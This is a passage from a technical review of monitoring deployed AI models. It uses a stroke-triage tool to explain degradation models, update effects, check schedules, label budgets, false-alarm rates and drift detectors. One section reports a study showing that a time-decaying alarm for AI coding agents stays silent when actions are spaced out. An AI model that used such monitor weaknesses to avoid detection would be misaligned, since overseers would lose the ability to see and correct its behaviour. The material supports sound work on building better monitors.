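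$$d \sim \text{Normal}(\mu\,\Delta t,\ \sigma^2\,\Delta t) \quad \text{(Wiener)}, \qquad d \sim \text{Gamma}(k\,\Delta t,\ c) \quad \text{(gamma)}.$$

In the Wiener process, $\mu$ is the average loss per week and $\sigma$ sets how much the loss varies. In the gamma process, $k\,\Delta t$ is the shape of the distribution and $c$ is its scale, so the average loss per week is $kc$. The main difference is that a gamma loss is always positive, while a Wiener loss can be negative, so the system can improve for a while without repair.

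Suppose the weekly loss has a mean of 0.004 and a standard deviation of 0.004 in both processes. Accuracy then rises in about 16% of weeks in the Wiener version and never rises in the gamma version. After ten weeks, the total loss has a standard deviation of about 0.013 in both. About 95% of Wiener runs therefore have a true accuracy between 0.875 and 0.925 at week 10, when the fixed trace is at exactly 0.900. By then, some of these tools have dropped a level weeks earlier, and others are still well above the boundary.

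*LAST-RAG* recommends the gamma process when the measurement directly gives the size of an irreversible loss, such as the depth of corrosion, and the Wiener process for an indicator that can rise and fall even while the underlying damage gets worse. The triage tool loses accuracy because patients, scanners and treatments come to differ from those in its training data. Some of these changes reverse, as when an unusual winter mix of patients returns to normal, so a Wiener process is usually the better choice for modelling its accuracy. A gamma process would suit a loss that cannot reverse, such as one caused by hospitals gradually replacing an old type of scanner.

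The choice between a Wiener and a gamma process also affects which alarms count as correct. On a Wiener trace, a tool near the boundary can drop a level and regain it without an update, and an alarm raised before it recovers is correct. On a gamma trace without shocks, the level stays down until someone intervenes, so a designer who uses only these traces cannot test how the monitor handles a gradual recovery.

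Engineers have long used these models in maintenance. According to *Reliability and Preventive Maintenance for Multivariate Gamma Degradation with Shared Random Effects* (2026), Abdel-Hameed was the first to describe cumulative wear as a gamma process, in 1975, and studied how long a device lasts before its wear reaches a failure threshold. Finding the time until a tool drops a level is the same mathematical problem. Van Noortwijk (2009), in *A survey of the application of gamma processes in maintenance*, reports that engineers have increasingly used gamma processes since 1975 to decide when to inspect and maintain equipment. Whitmore's 1995 paper on the Wiener process, which *Parametric inference in a perturbed gamma degradation process* (2010) cites, estimated wear from measurements that contain error, which is the same distinction as the one between $q_t$ and $m_t$.

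Different requirements can follow different processes. *Maintenance policy for a system with a weighted linear combination* (2024) studies a system whose condition is a weighted sum of several kinds of wear, some of which can be gamma processes and others Wiener processes. For the triage tool, accuracy could follow a Wiener process, while the share of patients on a new treatment missing from the model's training data could follow a gamma process, at least until that share nears 100%. A designer testing trustworthiness levels should keep the requirements separate instead of adding them up, because the level function takes each one as a separate input.

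### Shocks

Esary and Marshall (1973), in *Shock Models and Wear Processes*, studied a device hit by shocks that arrive as a Poisson process, meaning at a constant average rate and independently of one another. If $\lambda$ is the average number of shocks per week and $\bar{P}_k$ is the probability that the device survives the first $k$ shocks, the probability that it is still working after $t$ weeks is

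$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \frac{e^{-\lambda t}(\lambda t)^k}{k!}\,\bar{P}_k.$$

The fraction is the probability of exactly $k$ shocks in that time. With an average of one shock per 26 weeks, about 37% of 26-week traces contain no shock, 37% contain one and 26% contain two or more. A designer who puts exactly one shock into every trace leaves out the traces with no shocks, which are needed to count false alarms, and those in which a second shock arrives before anyone has dealt with the first.

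The designer also has to decide how large each shock is, how long it lasts and whether it leaves any damage behind. *On a terminating shock process with independent wear increments* (Cha and Finkelstein, 2009) combines extreme shock models, in which only the current shock matters, with cumulative ones, in which the effects of earlier shocks add up. The data fault in the 26-week trace is an extreme shock, since it sends the tool to level 1 by itself and then disappears completely. Three small changes to the hospital's software would be cumulative shocks if each permanently reduced accuracy by 0.02. Starting from 0.940, and ignoring gradual loss, accuracy would fall to 0.920, 0.900 and then 0.880. Only the third change would lower the level, although all three contribute equally to the fall in accuracy.

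Shocks may also be correlated, because one event can damage several things at once. A Poisson process assumes they are independent. Suppose one fault cuts accuracy, another stops the tool's logs, and each has a 1 in 26 chance of occurring in any given week. If the faults are independent, both will begin in the same week about once in 13 years, but if a single network failure causes both, this will happen about twice a year. A monitor that calculates accuracy from the logs would then lose its data just as accuracy fell. A simulation with independent shocks would almost never include such a week, so it would make the monitor look much safer than it is.

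Slow losses can be correlated too. *Reliability and Preventive Maintenance for Multivariate Gamma Degradation with Shared Random Effects* links several gamma processes through shared random effects and adds cumulative damage from environmental shocks. In a simulation of triage tools, the designer could draw one number for each hospital that speeds up or slows down all its losses. At a hospital with a fast-changing population, accuracy would then fall quickly and the subgroup gap would widen quickly.

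A system in poor condition may also suffer more shocks. According to the same paper, Bagdonavičius and Nikulin published gamma models in 2001 in which the shock rate depends on how far the unit has degraded. For example, doctors who distrust a deteriorating triage tool might start correcting its inputs by hand, which introduces new errors. The designer could represent this by setting the rate to one shock per 26 weeks at level 3 and one per 13 weeks at level 2. Slow losses and sudden faults would then tend to occur together, and a monitor that detected the slow loss early would have a better chance of preventing the faults.

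### Updates as imperfect repair

In reliability engineering, the nearest equivalent to an update is a repair. Doyen (2010) describes two extreme assumptions, that maintenance leaves a system "as bad as old" or makes it "as good as new", and places real maintenance between them. In Brown and Proschan's *Imperfect repair*, a repair makes the device as good as new with probability $p$, and otherwise gets it working again but only as good as a working device of the same age. Under this model, the update in the 26-week trace would either restore accuracy to 0.940 or leave it at 0.876.

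*A Summary of Periodic Replacement with Minimal Repair at Failure* (Nakagawa, 1981) includes a model in which maintenance makes a unit $x$ units of time younger. The update in week 16 raises the tool's accuracy to 0.930, the level it would have had after 2.5 weeks, so the update makes the tool 13.5 weeks younger. The designer could also describe the update as removing 84% of the accumulated loss. The two descriptions are equivalent only while the tool loses the same amount of accuracy every week.

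Suppose instead that the loss accelerates, so that a tool of age $a$ weeks has lost $0.00025a^2$ in accuracy. At week 16 it has again lost 0.064, and the update again restores 0.054. If the update returns the tool to an earlier effective age, that age is now about 6.3 weeks, and the tool will lose another 0.003 in the next week. If the update only reverses past losses, the tool's age is still 16 weeks, and it will lose 0.008. Accuracy is the same on the day of the update in both cases, but the hospital will need the next update much sooner in the second. *Stochastic comparisons of imperfect maintenance models for a gamma deteriorating system* (2024) compares two models of imperfect repair for a system that is repaired at regular intervals and whose wear follows a gamma process that can speed up or slow down with age.

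Updates to AI systems can also fall outside Doyen's two extremes. A retrained model may be better than the original ever was, or worse than the version it replaces. Because it may do better on one requirement and worse on another, $u_t$ should be a list of effects, one for each requirement.

A designer needs some idea of how often updates fall short of expectations. In *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) simulated successive updates using real records from 496 children and young people with type 1 diabetes. Their model predicted whether a patient would have a high-risk week, defined as one with more than three episodes in which blood glucose stayed above 250 mg/dL for at least three hours. They divided each of four datasets into six batches by date, retrained the model as each new batch arrived, and tested it on the next batch.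 They also tested every version on the same held-out patients, so that a difference in difficulty between batches would not be mistaken for a change in the model.

The researchers compared four strategies: never retraining, retraining on all earlier records, retraining on a random subset of earlier records, and retraining on only the latest batch. Average AUROC was 0.59 to 0.62 without retraining and 0.64 to 0.65 with all earlier records. Retraining on the latest batch gave 0.60 to 0.61, almost the same as not retraining. The random subsets were about as large as a batch but gave 0.64 to 0.65, so the latest batch probably did worse because it lacked variety, not because it was small. The provider in the stroke-triage story retrained its tool on a rolling window of recent cases, so its updates could have the same weakness.

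Bilionis and colleagues also conclude that retraining on the latest batch consistently widened disparities between groups of patients, but their averages only partly support this. The difference in true positive rates between older and younger children was 0.17 after retraining on the latest batch and 0.12 after retraining on all the records. But the difference between boys and girls was 0.13 with the latest batch, the smallest of the four strategies, and 0.16 with all the records. A generator should therefore allow the same type of update to widen one gap and narrow another.

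Up to 7% of predictions flipped between successive versions of the model. The researchers called a patient's predictions unstable if more than 20% of them flipped, which was the case for 5.4% of patients from lower-income households and 3.6% of those from higher-income ones. Overall accuracy and AUROC didn't always reveal these differences. A generator that produces only summary figures cannot reproduce flips, because it has no individual patients. To test whether a monitor detects flips, a designer has to run real or simulated patients through both versions of the model. The percentages in this study may not apply to other tools, because the model was weak (an AUROC of 0.65) and all the patients had the same disease.

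### When an update moves the baseline

An update can change the monitor's reference data. Ferrario and Hatherley explain that drift detection usually compares new data with reference data, often the current model's training data. When the provider retrains the triage tool on scans from the upgraded scanners, those scans become the reference. An alarm about the upgrade will then stop, whether or not the new model handles the scans well. If the provider later returns to the old model but does not restore the old reference data, the alarm will stay off even though the old model is again receiving unfamiliar images.

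The same problem affects accuracy. Suppose an alarm goes off when accuracy is more than 0.045 below its baseline. In the 26-week trace, ignoring the data fault, a monitor that keeps the accuracy at deployment, 0.940, as its baseline would in week 25 raise its first alarm since the update. A monitor that resets its baseline to 0.930 at the update would raise that alarm in week 28 if the same loss continued.

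A simulation therefore has to store the baseline as well as the accuracy, and specify which updates change the baseline. Both versions are worth testing because, as with the disclosure rule, each can miss a change that the other detects.

The designer also has to decide what triggers an update. In the 26-week trace, the update happens in week 16 whatever the monitor does. In practice, as Ferrario and Hatherley describe, a drift alarm can itself lead to retraining or a return to an earlier version. A monitor that raises its alarm in week 12 would then bring the update forward and change the rest of the trace. To compare two monitors under this assumption, the designer has to run the simulation separately for each rather than apply both to one finished trace. Both runs have to start from the same conditions and use the same random shocks, so that they differ only after the first alarm.

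### The scenarios in Ferrario's paper

The synthetic traces in Ferrario's July 2026 paper combine most of these elements and also include mixed cadences and a comparison of systems. The paper's two diagnostics, boundary margins and profile drift, should behave differently in these scenarios, and the 26-week trace gives an idea of how.

During gradual degradation, the boundary margin shrinks before the level changes. It falls from 0.040 in week 0 to zero in week 10, so a hospital that watched it would have weeks to prepare. A shock comes without this warning. The margin is still 0.022 in week 18, but the tool is at level 1 in week 19. At the update, profile drift since deployment falls from 0.060 to 0.010 because accuracy is again close to its original value. However, the provider has just replaced the model, and doctors may find the new model's recommendations less familiar than the old one's.

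To simulate requirements that are measured at different intervals, a designer can generate the true value of every requirement each week and then hide the values that the hospital would not have measured that week. If the hospital checks accuracy monthly and counts transfers weekly, most weeks have a new count and an old accuracy figure. The designer then has to choose whether the level function uses the old figure or returns every level that would be possible given the missing figure.

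Comparing systems requires traces that expose each system to the same chance events. If one triage tool happens to receive three shocks and its competitor none, the shocks could account for any difference between their results. The designer can give both tools the same shocks and the same changes in patients, so that any remaining difference comes from the tools.

Even then, two tools can have the same levels while deteriorating at different rates. Suppose tool A starts at an accuracy of 0.940 and loses 0.004 a week, while tool B starts at 0.920 and loses 0.002. Both reach 0.900 in week 10 and drop to level 2 in week 11. Without updates or shocks, their levels match in all 26 weeks, but by the end A is at 0.836 and B at 0.868. A hospital choosing between them in week 0 would see both at level 3 and might pick A for its higher accuracy. A would also have the better boundary margin, but neither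 a level nor a margin from a single date includes the rate of loss.

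## What does the frequency of observation change?

A hospital knows its tool's level only on days when somebody measures it. In the 26-week trace, the true level drops in week 11, rises with the update in week 16, collapses with the data fault in week 19, recovers in week 21 and drops again in week 24. The number of these changes the hospital notices depends on how often it checks and which week it starts.

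### The same 26 weeks on four schedules

The table shows what the hospital would record if it started in week 0 and every check gave the exact accuracy.

| Interval | Weeks checked | Levels recorded |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 0 to 26 | Every change, in the week it happens |
| Four weeks | 0, 4, 8, 12, 16, 20, 24 | 3, 3, 3, 2, 3, 1, 2 |
| Eight weeks | 0, 8, 16, 24 | 3, 3, 3, 2 |
| Thirteen weeks | 0, 13, 26 | 3, 2, 2 |

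With four-weekly checks, the hospital finds the first drop one week late and catches the data fault in its second week. It misses the tool's return to level 3 in weeks 21 to 23, so the record goes straight from level 1 to level 2. The fault is over by then and gradual loss has caused the new drop, but the record looks like an incomplete recovery from the fault.

When the hospital checks every eight weeks, it measures accuracies of 0.940, 0.908, 0.930 and 0.898. It misses the first drop, which begins three weeks after the second check and ends with the update, just before the third. It also misses the data fault, which begins and ends between the last two checks. The record therefore shows a single drop in six months.

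A hospital that checks only every thirteen weeks still finds the first drop, because the tool is at level 2 from week 11 to week 15 and a check falls in week 13. Eight-weekly checks in weeks 8 and 16 miss it. If the eight-weekly checks had started in week 3, those in weeks 11 and 19 would have found both the drop and the fault. Five of the eight possible starting weeks for an eight-weekly schedule lead to a check during the first drop, compared with only five of thirteen for a thirteen-weekly schedule. A designer who tests each schedule on one trace from one starting date can therefore rank the schedules in the wrong order, and should try every starting week.

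### Faults between checks

The same reasoning gives a general result. Let $\Delta$ be the interval between checks and $d$ the duration of a fault, and suppose that the fault starts at a time unrelated to the schedule. The time $W$ from the start of the fault to the next check is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and $\Delta$. The check falls within the fault if $W$ is less than $d$, so

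$$P(\text{checked during the fault}) = \min\left(1, \frac{d}{\Delta}\right), \qquad E[W] = \frac{\Delta}{2}.$$

The two-week data fault had a 50% chance of coinciding with a check if checks were made every four weeks, 25% if every eight weeks and 15% if every thirteen weeks, so the hospital that checked every four weeks was lucky to find it.

On average, the next check comes $\Delta/2$ after a lasting change, which is two weeks on the four-weekly schedule and six and a half weeks on the thirteen-weekly one. The average is slightly shorter if time moves in whole steps and a check can reveal a change that happens in the same step. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (Cao, 2026) gives it as $(a-1)/2$ steps for a check every $a$ steps. If the change happens in the step right after a check, the next check comes $a-1$ steps later.

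Average delays can be misleading when the hospital misses some faults altogether. If a fault's duration $d$ is shorter than the interval between reviews, the hospital may miss it, and when it does find such a fault, it takes $d/2$ on average. With quarterly reviews, the hospital would find ten-day faults after an average of five days, but it would find only about one in nine of them. A simulation should therefore report the share of missed faults alongside the delay.

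The formulas also fail if the timing of faults is related to the schedule. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) includes recurring drift among its test patterns, in which conditions deteriorate and recover at regular intervals. Suppose the triage tool has a fault for one week in every four. Four-weekly checks will coincide with either every episode or none, so there is a 75% chance of missing six episodes in a row. If the hospital picked a random week in each four-week period, that chance would fall to 18%. Random dates would also make it harder for a provider to release a risky update just after a review.

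### Noise in each reading

So far every reading has been exact, but a hospital estimates accuracy from a sample. If the true accuracy is $p$ and a neurologist checks $n$ randomly chosen cases, the standard error of the reading is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

In week 8 of the trace, the true accuracy is 0.908, just inside level 3. A hospital that checks 200 cases that week may well record a drop below 0.90 that hasn't happened yet. With 200 cases, the standard error is 0.020, and the normal approximation gives a 35% chance of a reading below 0.90. The exact binomial probability of fewer than 180 correct answers is about 30%. With 5,000 cases, the standard error is 0.004 and the chance is about 2.5%.

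A check may also miss a real drop in accuracy. In week 12, the true accuracy is 0.892, but a sample of 200 will give a reading of 0.90 or higher about 40% of the time. The formula $\min(1, d/\Delta)$ gives only the chance that somebody checks during the fault, not the chance that the check detects it. On an eight-weekly schedule with a random starting week, the chance of checking during the first drop is 63%, but the chance of both checking then and getting a reading below 0.90 from 200 cases is about 41%.

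The noise matters more when the change is small. Four weeks of gradual loss lower accuracy by 0.016, which is less than one standard error with 200 cases. The data fault lowers accuracy to about 0.66, and even a sample of 25 cases would then show 0.90 or higher only about 0.3% of the time. A small sample is therefore enough to detect a large shock if someone takes it in the right week. Detecting a slow loss requires many cases but is less urgent.

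### Spending a fixed number of labels

A label is a correct answer for one case, supplied here by the neurologist. Suppose the hospital can obtain an average of 50 labels a week. It could use them in any of these ways.

| Interval | Cases per check | Chance of a check during a two-week fault | Average wait after a lasting change | Chance that a tool with accuracy 0.92 reads below 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
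| One week | 50 | 100% | 0.5 weeks | 21% |
| Four weeks | 200 | 50% | 2 weeks | 12% |
| Eight weeks | 400 | 25% | 4 weeks | 6% |
| Thirteen weeks | 650 | 15% | 6.5 weeks | 3% |

Frequent small samples miss fewer faults than rare large ones, but each gives a less reliable reading. This tradeoff is less severe than it looks in the table because the hospital can pool its samples. Four weekly samples of 50 together give the same precision as one sample of 200, and any one of them might reveal the data fault. If sampling more often takes no extra work beyond the labeling, it is better to spread the labels out.

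Large, infrequent reviews make more sense when each review requires a fixed amount of preparation. If preparing a review takes the neurologist as long as judging 30 cases, weekly reviews would use 60% of the budget on preparation and four-weekly reviews 15%. Weekly readings also give a sound tool more chances to cross a limit by accident, so the alarm rule has to suit the interval between readings. *Monitorology* (Malek, 2019) describes malware detection experiments with readings every 2 to 16 seconds. Longer intervals made detection only slightly worse, provided the researchers adjusted the alarm threshold.

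A hospital can also estimate accuracy more precisely from the same number of labels by choosing which cases to label. Suppose 80% of cases are easy and the tool is right on 97% of them, while 20% are borderline and it is right on 65%. Its overall accuracy is 0.906. With 200 labels from randomly chosen cases, the standard error is 0.021. If the neurologist instead judges 82 borderline cases and 118 easy ones, and the hospital weights the accuracy in each group by that group's share of all cases, the standard error falls to 0.016. A random sample would need about 317 cases to reach the same standard error.

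*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli, 2026) combines this kind of grouping with unequal chances of selection for individual cases. Even with imperfect guesses about which cases are difficult, the estimates remain unbiased and, under mild conditions, are more precise than with either technique alone. Very poor guesses can reduce the gain.

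### Letting events prompt a check

The schedules so far depend only on the calendar. Malek calls this time-triggered monitoring. In event-triggered monitoring, a change in the system prompts a measurement, and a hybrid scheme uses both. The triage tool's inputs take almost no effort to observe, so the hospital could compare scans every day and ask the neurologist for labels only when the scans start to look different.

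Ginart, Zhang and Zou's *MLDemon* (2021) proposes a method that estimates a model's current performance from unlabelled inputs and a small number of labels, and decides when to ask experts for more labels within a limited budget. In tests on datasets with diverse kinds of drift, the method outperformed existing approaches.

Cao worked out how much time a monitor can save by using the inputs in this way. The monitor should raise an alarm when a model's error rate rises above a limit $\tau$. Since a change in the inputs may be harmless, the inputs only influence when the monitor requests labels, and the alarm depends on the labels themselves. Let $b$ be the share of cases that the budget allows to be labelled in normal conditions. For a monitor that decides when to request labels from past labels alone, Cao proves that the worst-case delay, counted in cases, is at least roughly

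$$\frac{\log A}{h(r)} + \frac{1}{b}.$$

Here $A$ sets how strictly the monitor avoids false alarms, and $h(r)$ measures how easily labels distinguish the new error rate $r$ from the limit. The ratio $\log A/h(r)$ is the number of cases needed to gather enough evidence even if every case has a label. The extra $1/b$ is the wait for the next label, which is 100 cases if the budget covers 1% of them. Practical monitors take much longer than this lower bound. In a synthetic experiment, a family of label-only rules took longer than full labelling by 33 to 39 times $1/b$.

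Cao also tested monitors on models trained with Californian census data. One model, which predicted income, had an error rate of 17.1% in California. Inputs from South Dakota and Washington, DC differed from the Californian ones by similar amounts, but the error rate was 27.8% in South Dakota and 14.9% in DC. Across the harmful shifts in two prediction tasks, the best of three label-only monitors took 3.4 to 19.5 times as long to raise an alarm as a monitor that used input changes to trigger labelling. The input-triggered monitor's advantage was largest with the smallest budgets.

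The input-triggered monitor did very badly when Cao changed the model's errors without changing the inputs. In one of these tests, with a labelling budget of 0.2%, it raised no alarm within 200,000 cases in any of 500 runs. A label-only monitor failed to raise one in 2 runs, and a hybrid that split the budget equally between the two approaches failed in 49. In DC, where the model had improved, the input-triggered monitor requested more than 99% of the labels, because the budget limited its requests only while conditions were normal. A hospital using such a monitor might pay a neurologist to check almost every case after a harmless scanner upgrade.

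*Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling* (2026) studies software that identifies devices from their network traffic. In each period, the number of labels collected to retrain the model is a fixed maximum multiplied by the drift detected now and divided by the largest drift detected so far. This reduced labelling from 0.1% of the traffic to about 0.083%, while the F1 score, a measure of classification quality, fell from 0.897 to 0.893. However, no traffic is labelled when no drift is detected, so a triage tool would be safer with a minimum, such as 50 labels a month whatever the inputs look like.

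The provider knows the date of each model update in advance, so the hospital could also check extra cases immediately after each one without needing a drift detector to identify the change. Rao and colleagues list the balance between automated and human-validated monitoring among the field's open questions, so there is no standard ratio for the hospital to adopt.

### Labels that arrive late

The delays calculated so far assume that a label arrives as soon as the hospital asks for it. If the hospital learns whether a transfer was right only from the patient's condition 13 weeks later, checking weekly instead of every four weeks reduces the average delay after a lasting change from 15 to 13.5 weeks. The hospital would gain more from asking a neurologist for an earlier opinion, even a less reliable one.

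Late labels can also describe a tool that is no longer in use. In the 26-week trace, the outcomes of patients treated during the first drop in week 11 would be known in week 24, eight weeks after the update replaced the model. An alarm based on those outcomes would be correct about the old model but might lead staff to withdraw the new one. The record therefore has to link each label to the date of the original recommendation and the model version that made it.

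The labels that arrive first may not be typical. Patients whose condition worsens may return within days, while those who recover are not assessed until a later appointment. If the hospital calculates each week's accuracy from the labels it has so far, recent weeks may always look worse than older ones. It can avoid this by measuring each week's accuracy after the same waiting time.

As Lamaakal and colleagues point out, a monitor cannot calculate the loss from an error until it has the label, so late labels delay both the monitoring and any certificate that the risk is acceptable. Monitoring the inputs can detect some drift before the labels arrive. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025) adapts control charts from manufacturing to this task and reports better detection than earlier methods when computing power is limited. But concept drift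 that leaves the inputs unchanged cannot be detected until the labels arrive.

Old labels can also delay a decision after new ones have arrived. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) measures how quickly new labels can replace outdated evidence when an operator is deciding whether to change a model. Suppose a hospital has 400 labels showing an accuracy of 0.93, and the true accuracy then falls to 0.85. If the hospital adds 50 labels a week, the combined accuracy will take about five weeks to fall below 0.90. With 800 old labels, it will take about ten weeks. Discarding old labels shortens the delay but makes each estimate noisier.

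### Requirements measured at different times

A trustworthiness profile usually contains readings of different ages. The hospital might count transfers every week, check accuracy every four weeks and measure the subgroup gap every six months. The resulting level can appear up to date even when one of the readings behind it is months old.

Suppose the update in week 16 raises accuracy from 0.876 to 0.930 but widens the subgroup gap from 0.03 to 0.07. The hospital measures accuracy that week but uses its old reading for the gap, so it records level 3 when the true level is 2. The error could last until the next gap measurement in week 26. The hospital could avoid combining readings from before and after an update by treating all earlier readings as out of date until somebody repeats them.

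Between updates, a reading could have an expiry date, calculated by dividing its boundary margin (the distance to the nearest boundary) by the fastest plausible rate of loss. In week 0 of the trace, accuracy is 0.040 above the boundary and falls by 0.004 a week, so the reading is good for ten weeks. By week 8 the margin is 0.008, and the next check is due within two weeks instead of eight. The method requires knowing how fast the tool can deteriorate, and it gives no protection against shocks. Sampling noise is also a problem, because the standard error with 200 cases equals five weeks of loss.

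The same problem arises within a single requirement, when a hospital checks some groups of patients more often than others. *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (2025) assigns most of each round of labels to parts of the data where the model has recently made large errors, and the rest to parts that nobody has checked for a while. With 100 labels and an 80:20 split, the neurologist might judge 80 cases like those the tool recently got wrong and 20 from neglected groups.

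### Monitors that forget by the clock

A monitor can also let the influence of old evidence fade, but it can then behave very differently depending on how often observations arrive. Modgil (2026), in *Bistable by Construction*, studied a monitor for AI coding agents, which use a language model to fix software through a series of actions such as reading files and running tests. The monitor keeps a score labelled "frustration", which rises with signs of trouble and decays towards a low baseline with a half-life of 150 seconds. The alarm is on whenever the score is 0.7 or higher.

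Modgil replayed 20 recorded debugging runs, keeping the agent's actions the same and changing only the time between them.

| Seconds between actions | Runs that reached the threshold | Median alarms per run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 of 20 | 18 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 18 |
| 5 | 19 of 20 | 16 |
| 15 | 14 of 20 | 4 |
| 30 | 5 of 20 | 0 |
| 60 | 1 of 20 | 0 |
| 150 to 600 | 0 of 20 | 0 |

With a second or less between actions, the score crossed the threshold in every run and then stayed above it almost all the time. With 150 seconds or more, the score never crossed it, even though the agents made the same mistakes.

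Modgil built a simpler monitor as a check. It adds 0.15 to the score for each error and multiplies the score by $2^{-\Delta t/150}$ between actions, where $\Delta t$ is the number of seconds between them. After one second, 99.5% of the score remains, so errors accumulate. After 60 seconds, only 76% remains. If actions were 60 seconds apart and every one were an error, the score would level off at about $0.15/(1-0.76)$, or 0.62, which is below the alarm threshold. In Modgil's replays of this monitor, no run reached the threshold at intervals of 60 seconds or more.

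To find out how fast agents act, Modgil timed five debugging runs by a small, fast model, gpt-5.4-mini. The median of the 65 intervals was 1.53 seconds, 90% were no longer than 2.33 seconds, and the longest was 15.87 seconds. This agent was therefore fast enough to cause constant alarms. When Modgil replayed the recorded runs with these irregular timings, in 19 of the 20 runs the score crossed the threshold once and did not cross back.

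A monitor that counts observations instead of seconds necessarily gave identical alarms at every interval, because its formula does not include elapsed time. The delay in real time still depends on the interval. For the hospital, a rule that requires two low readings in a row takes at least one week to confirm a drop with weekly checks and at least thirteen weeks with quarterly checks.

Modgil also tried an alarm that sounds only when the score rises past 0.7 and cannot sound again until the score falls below 0.5. It sounded at most three times per run, which solved the problem of constant alarms. But it depends on the same fading score, so it too was silent at intervals of 150 seconds or more. The alarm also did not reproduce human judgments about when to intervene, although Modgil had only one labelled run to test this on.

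The study began with a mistake in Modgil's earlier simulations, in which the replay software set the time between actions to zero, so the monitor's score never decayed. The range of intervals tested in the new study is also synthetic, because the original recordings contain no timings. The measured times come from one fast model working on small code repositories. Modgil did not measure the slow deployments in which the monitor would raise no alerts, such as those where a person must approve each action.

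The second version of the paper narrows an earlier claim that real coding agents in general act fast enough to cause constant alarms. It reports that agents acted more slowly in a companion study, which used larger models in a commercial agent system. That study's shorter sessions gave the monitor too little evidence to build up a high score, and no session reached the maximum. Whether the alarm gets stuck therefore depends on how long the session lasts and how fast the agent acts.

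## How are alarm rules tested, and how well do they do?

Once the hospital has chosen what to measure and how often, it needs an alarm rule. A designer can test the rule on synthetic traces in which the tool never changes, so any alarm is false, and on synthetic traces in which the tool gets worse on a known date.

### Measuring false alarms and missed changes

Suppose the designer generates 1,000 traces, each covering 26 weeks in which nothing changes, and the rule raises at least one alarm in 90 of them. Its false alarm rate is then 9% over 26 weeks. The rate has to include the period, because 9% per check would mean far more false alarms. The average time to a false alarm, which statisticians call the average run length, is how long the rule runs on average on an unchanging tool before its first alarm.

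In another 1,000 traces, accuracy drops in week 10. The rule raises its first alarm before week 10 in 35 traces, in week 10 or later in 800, and never in 165. The 35 early alarms are false. The rule detects the change in 800 of the other 965 traces, or 83%. The average detection delay covers only those 800 traces, so the designer has to report it alongside the 83%, as with faults that fall between checks.

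A designer can also ask for a guarantee. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) defines a strict one. Let $\tau$ be the time of the first alarm, with $\tau = \infty$ if there is none. A monitor is $\alpha$-valid if

$$P(\tau < \infty) \le \alpha$$

whenever the system behaves as specified. With $\alpha = 0.05$, at most one sound tool in 20 would ever set off an alarm, however long the hospital kept checking. A guarantee that the average run length is at least $c$ is weaker, because it allows any number of false alarms as long as they are rare enough.

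### The cost of checking again and again

A single check with a 5% chance of a false alarm seems safe. If the hospital repeats it every week for half a year and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{26} \approx 0.74.$$

A test designed for one fixed sample will eventually raise a false alarm if it runs forever, even on a stable model. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, describes this as a trap for anyone monitoring a deployed model. For example, if a test with a 5% false alarm rate is run every week on independent data, the chance of at least one false alarm within a year is 93%.

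Real checks often reuse data, so they are not independent. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, studied companies that use one language model, the judge, to score the answers of another. A common way to monitor the judge is to compare its recent scores with human scores, repeating a 5% significance test whenever a new score arrives. This raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing changed. On streams where Li introduced a change, 16 of the test's 60 alarms came before the change. Counting every alarm on a changed stream as a success would have credited the test with those 16 as well.

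The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of checks. With 26 checks and a permitted rate of 5%, each check may have a false alarm rate of only $0.05/26$, or about 0.19%. The chance of at least one false alarm is then at most 5%, even if the checks depend on one another.

The correction makes real changes harder to detect. Suppose the triage tool's normal accuracy is 0.92 and a neurologist judges 200 cases at each check. Under the normal approximation, the correction lowers the alarm limit from 0.888 to 0.865. If accuracy then falls to 0.88, each check has a 25% chance of triggering an alarm, compared with 64% without the correction, and the average wait for an alarm is 4 checks instead of 1.6. For many hospitals, the longer wait would be a reasonable trade-off for avoiding a 74% chance of a false alarm.

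Practice lags behind the theory. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), which studies risk decisions whose true outcomes arrive late, describes repeated threshold checks as a multiple-testing problem and sets out the statistical solution, but its own evaluation uses plain thresholds.

### Five drift detectors over 30 quiet days

Repeated checks are also a problem for monitors that watch the inputs for drift. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, counted how often five common drift detectors raise alarms when the inputs have not changed. Using about 30,000 census records with 14 features each, Singh simulated 30 days of monitoring by drawing a random batch each day. Singh tested batch sizes from 50 to 500 records and repeated every setting with five random seeds.

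The population stability index (PSI) is popular in credit scoring. It sorts a feature's values into bins and compares the share of records in each bin today, $p_i$, with the share in the reference data, $q_i$:

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (p_i - q_i)\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

Singh used ten bins and the usual alarm threshold of 0.2. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test also compares one feature at a time, while maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and least-squares density difference (LSDD) compare all the features together. Adversarial validation trains a classifier to tell today's records from the reference records and raises an alarm if the classifier does this too well.

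| Records per day | PSI | KS | MMD | LSDD | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 29.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 250 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 500 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

The table gives the average number of days out of 30 with a false alarm. With 50 records a day, PSI raised one every day. The threshold is 0.2 for every batch size, but chance raises PSI more in small batches. With ten bins and a large reference set, chance alone produces an average PSI of about $9/n$ for a batch of $n$ records, which is 0.18 for 50 records and 0.045 for 200.

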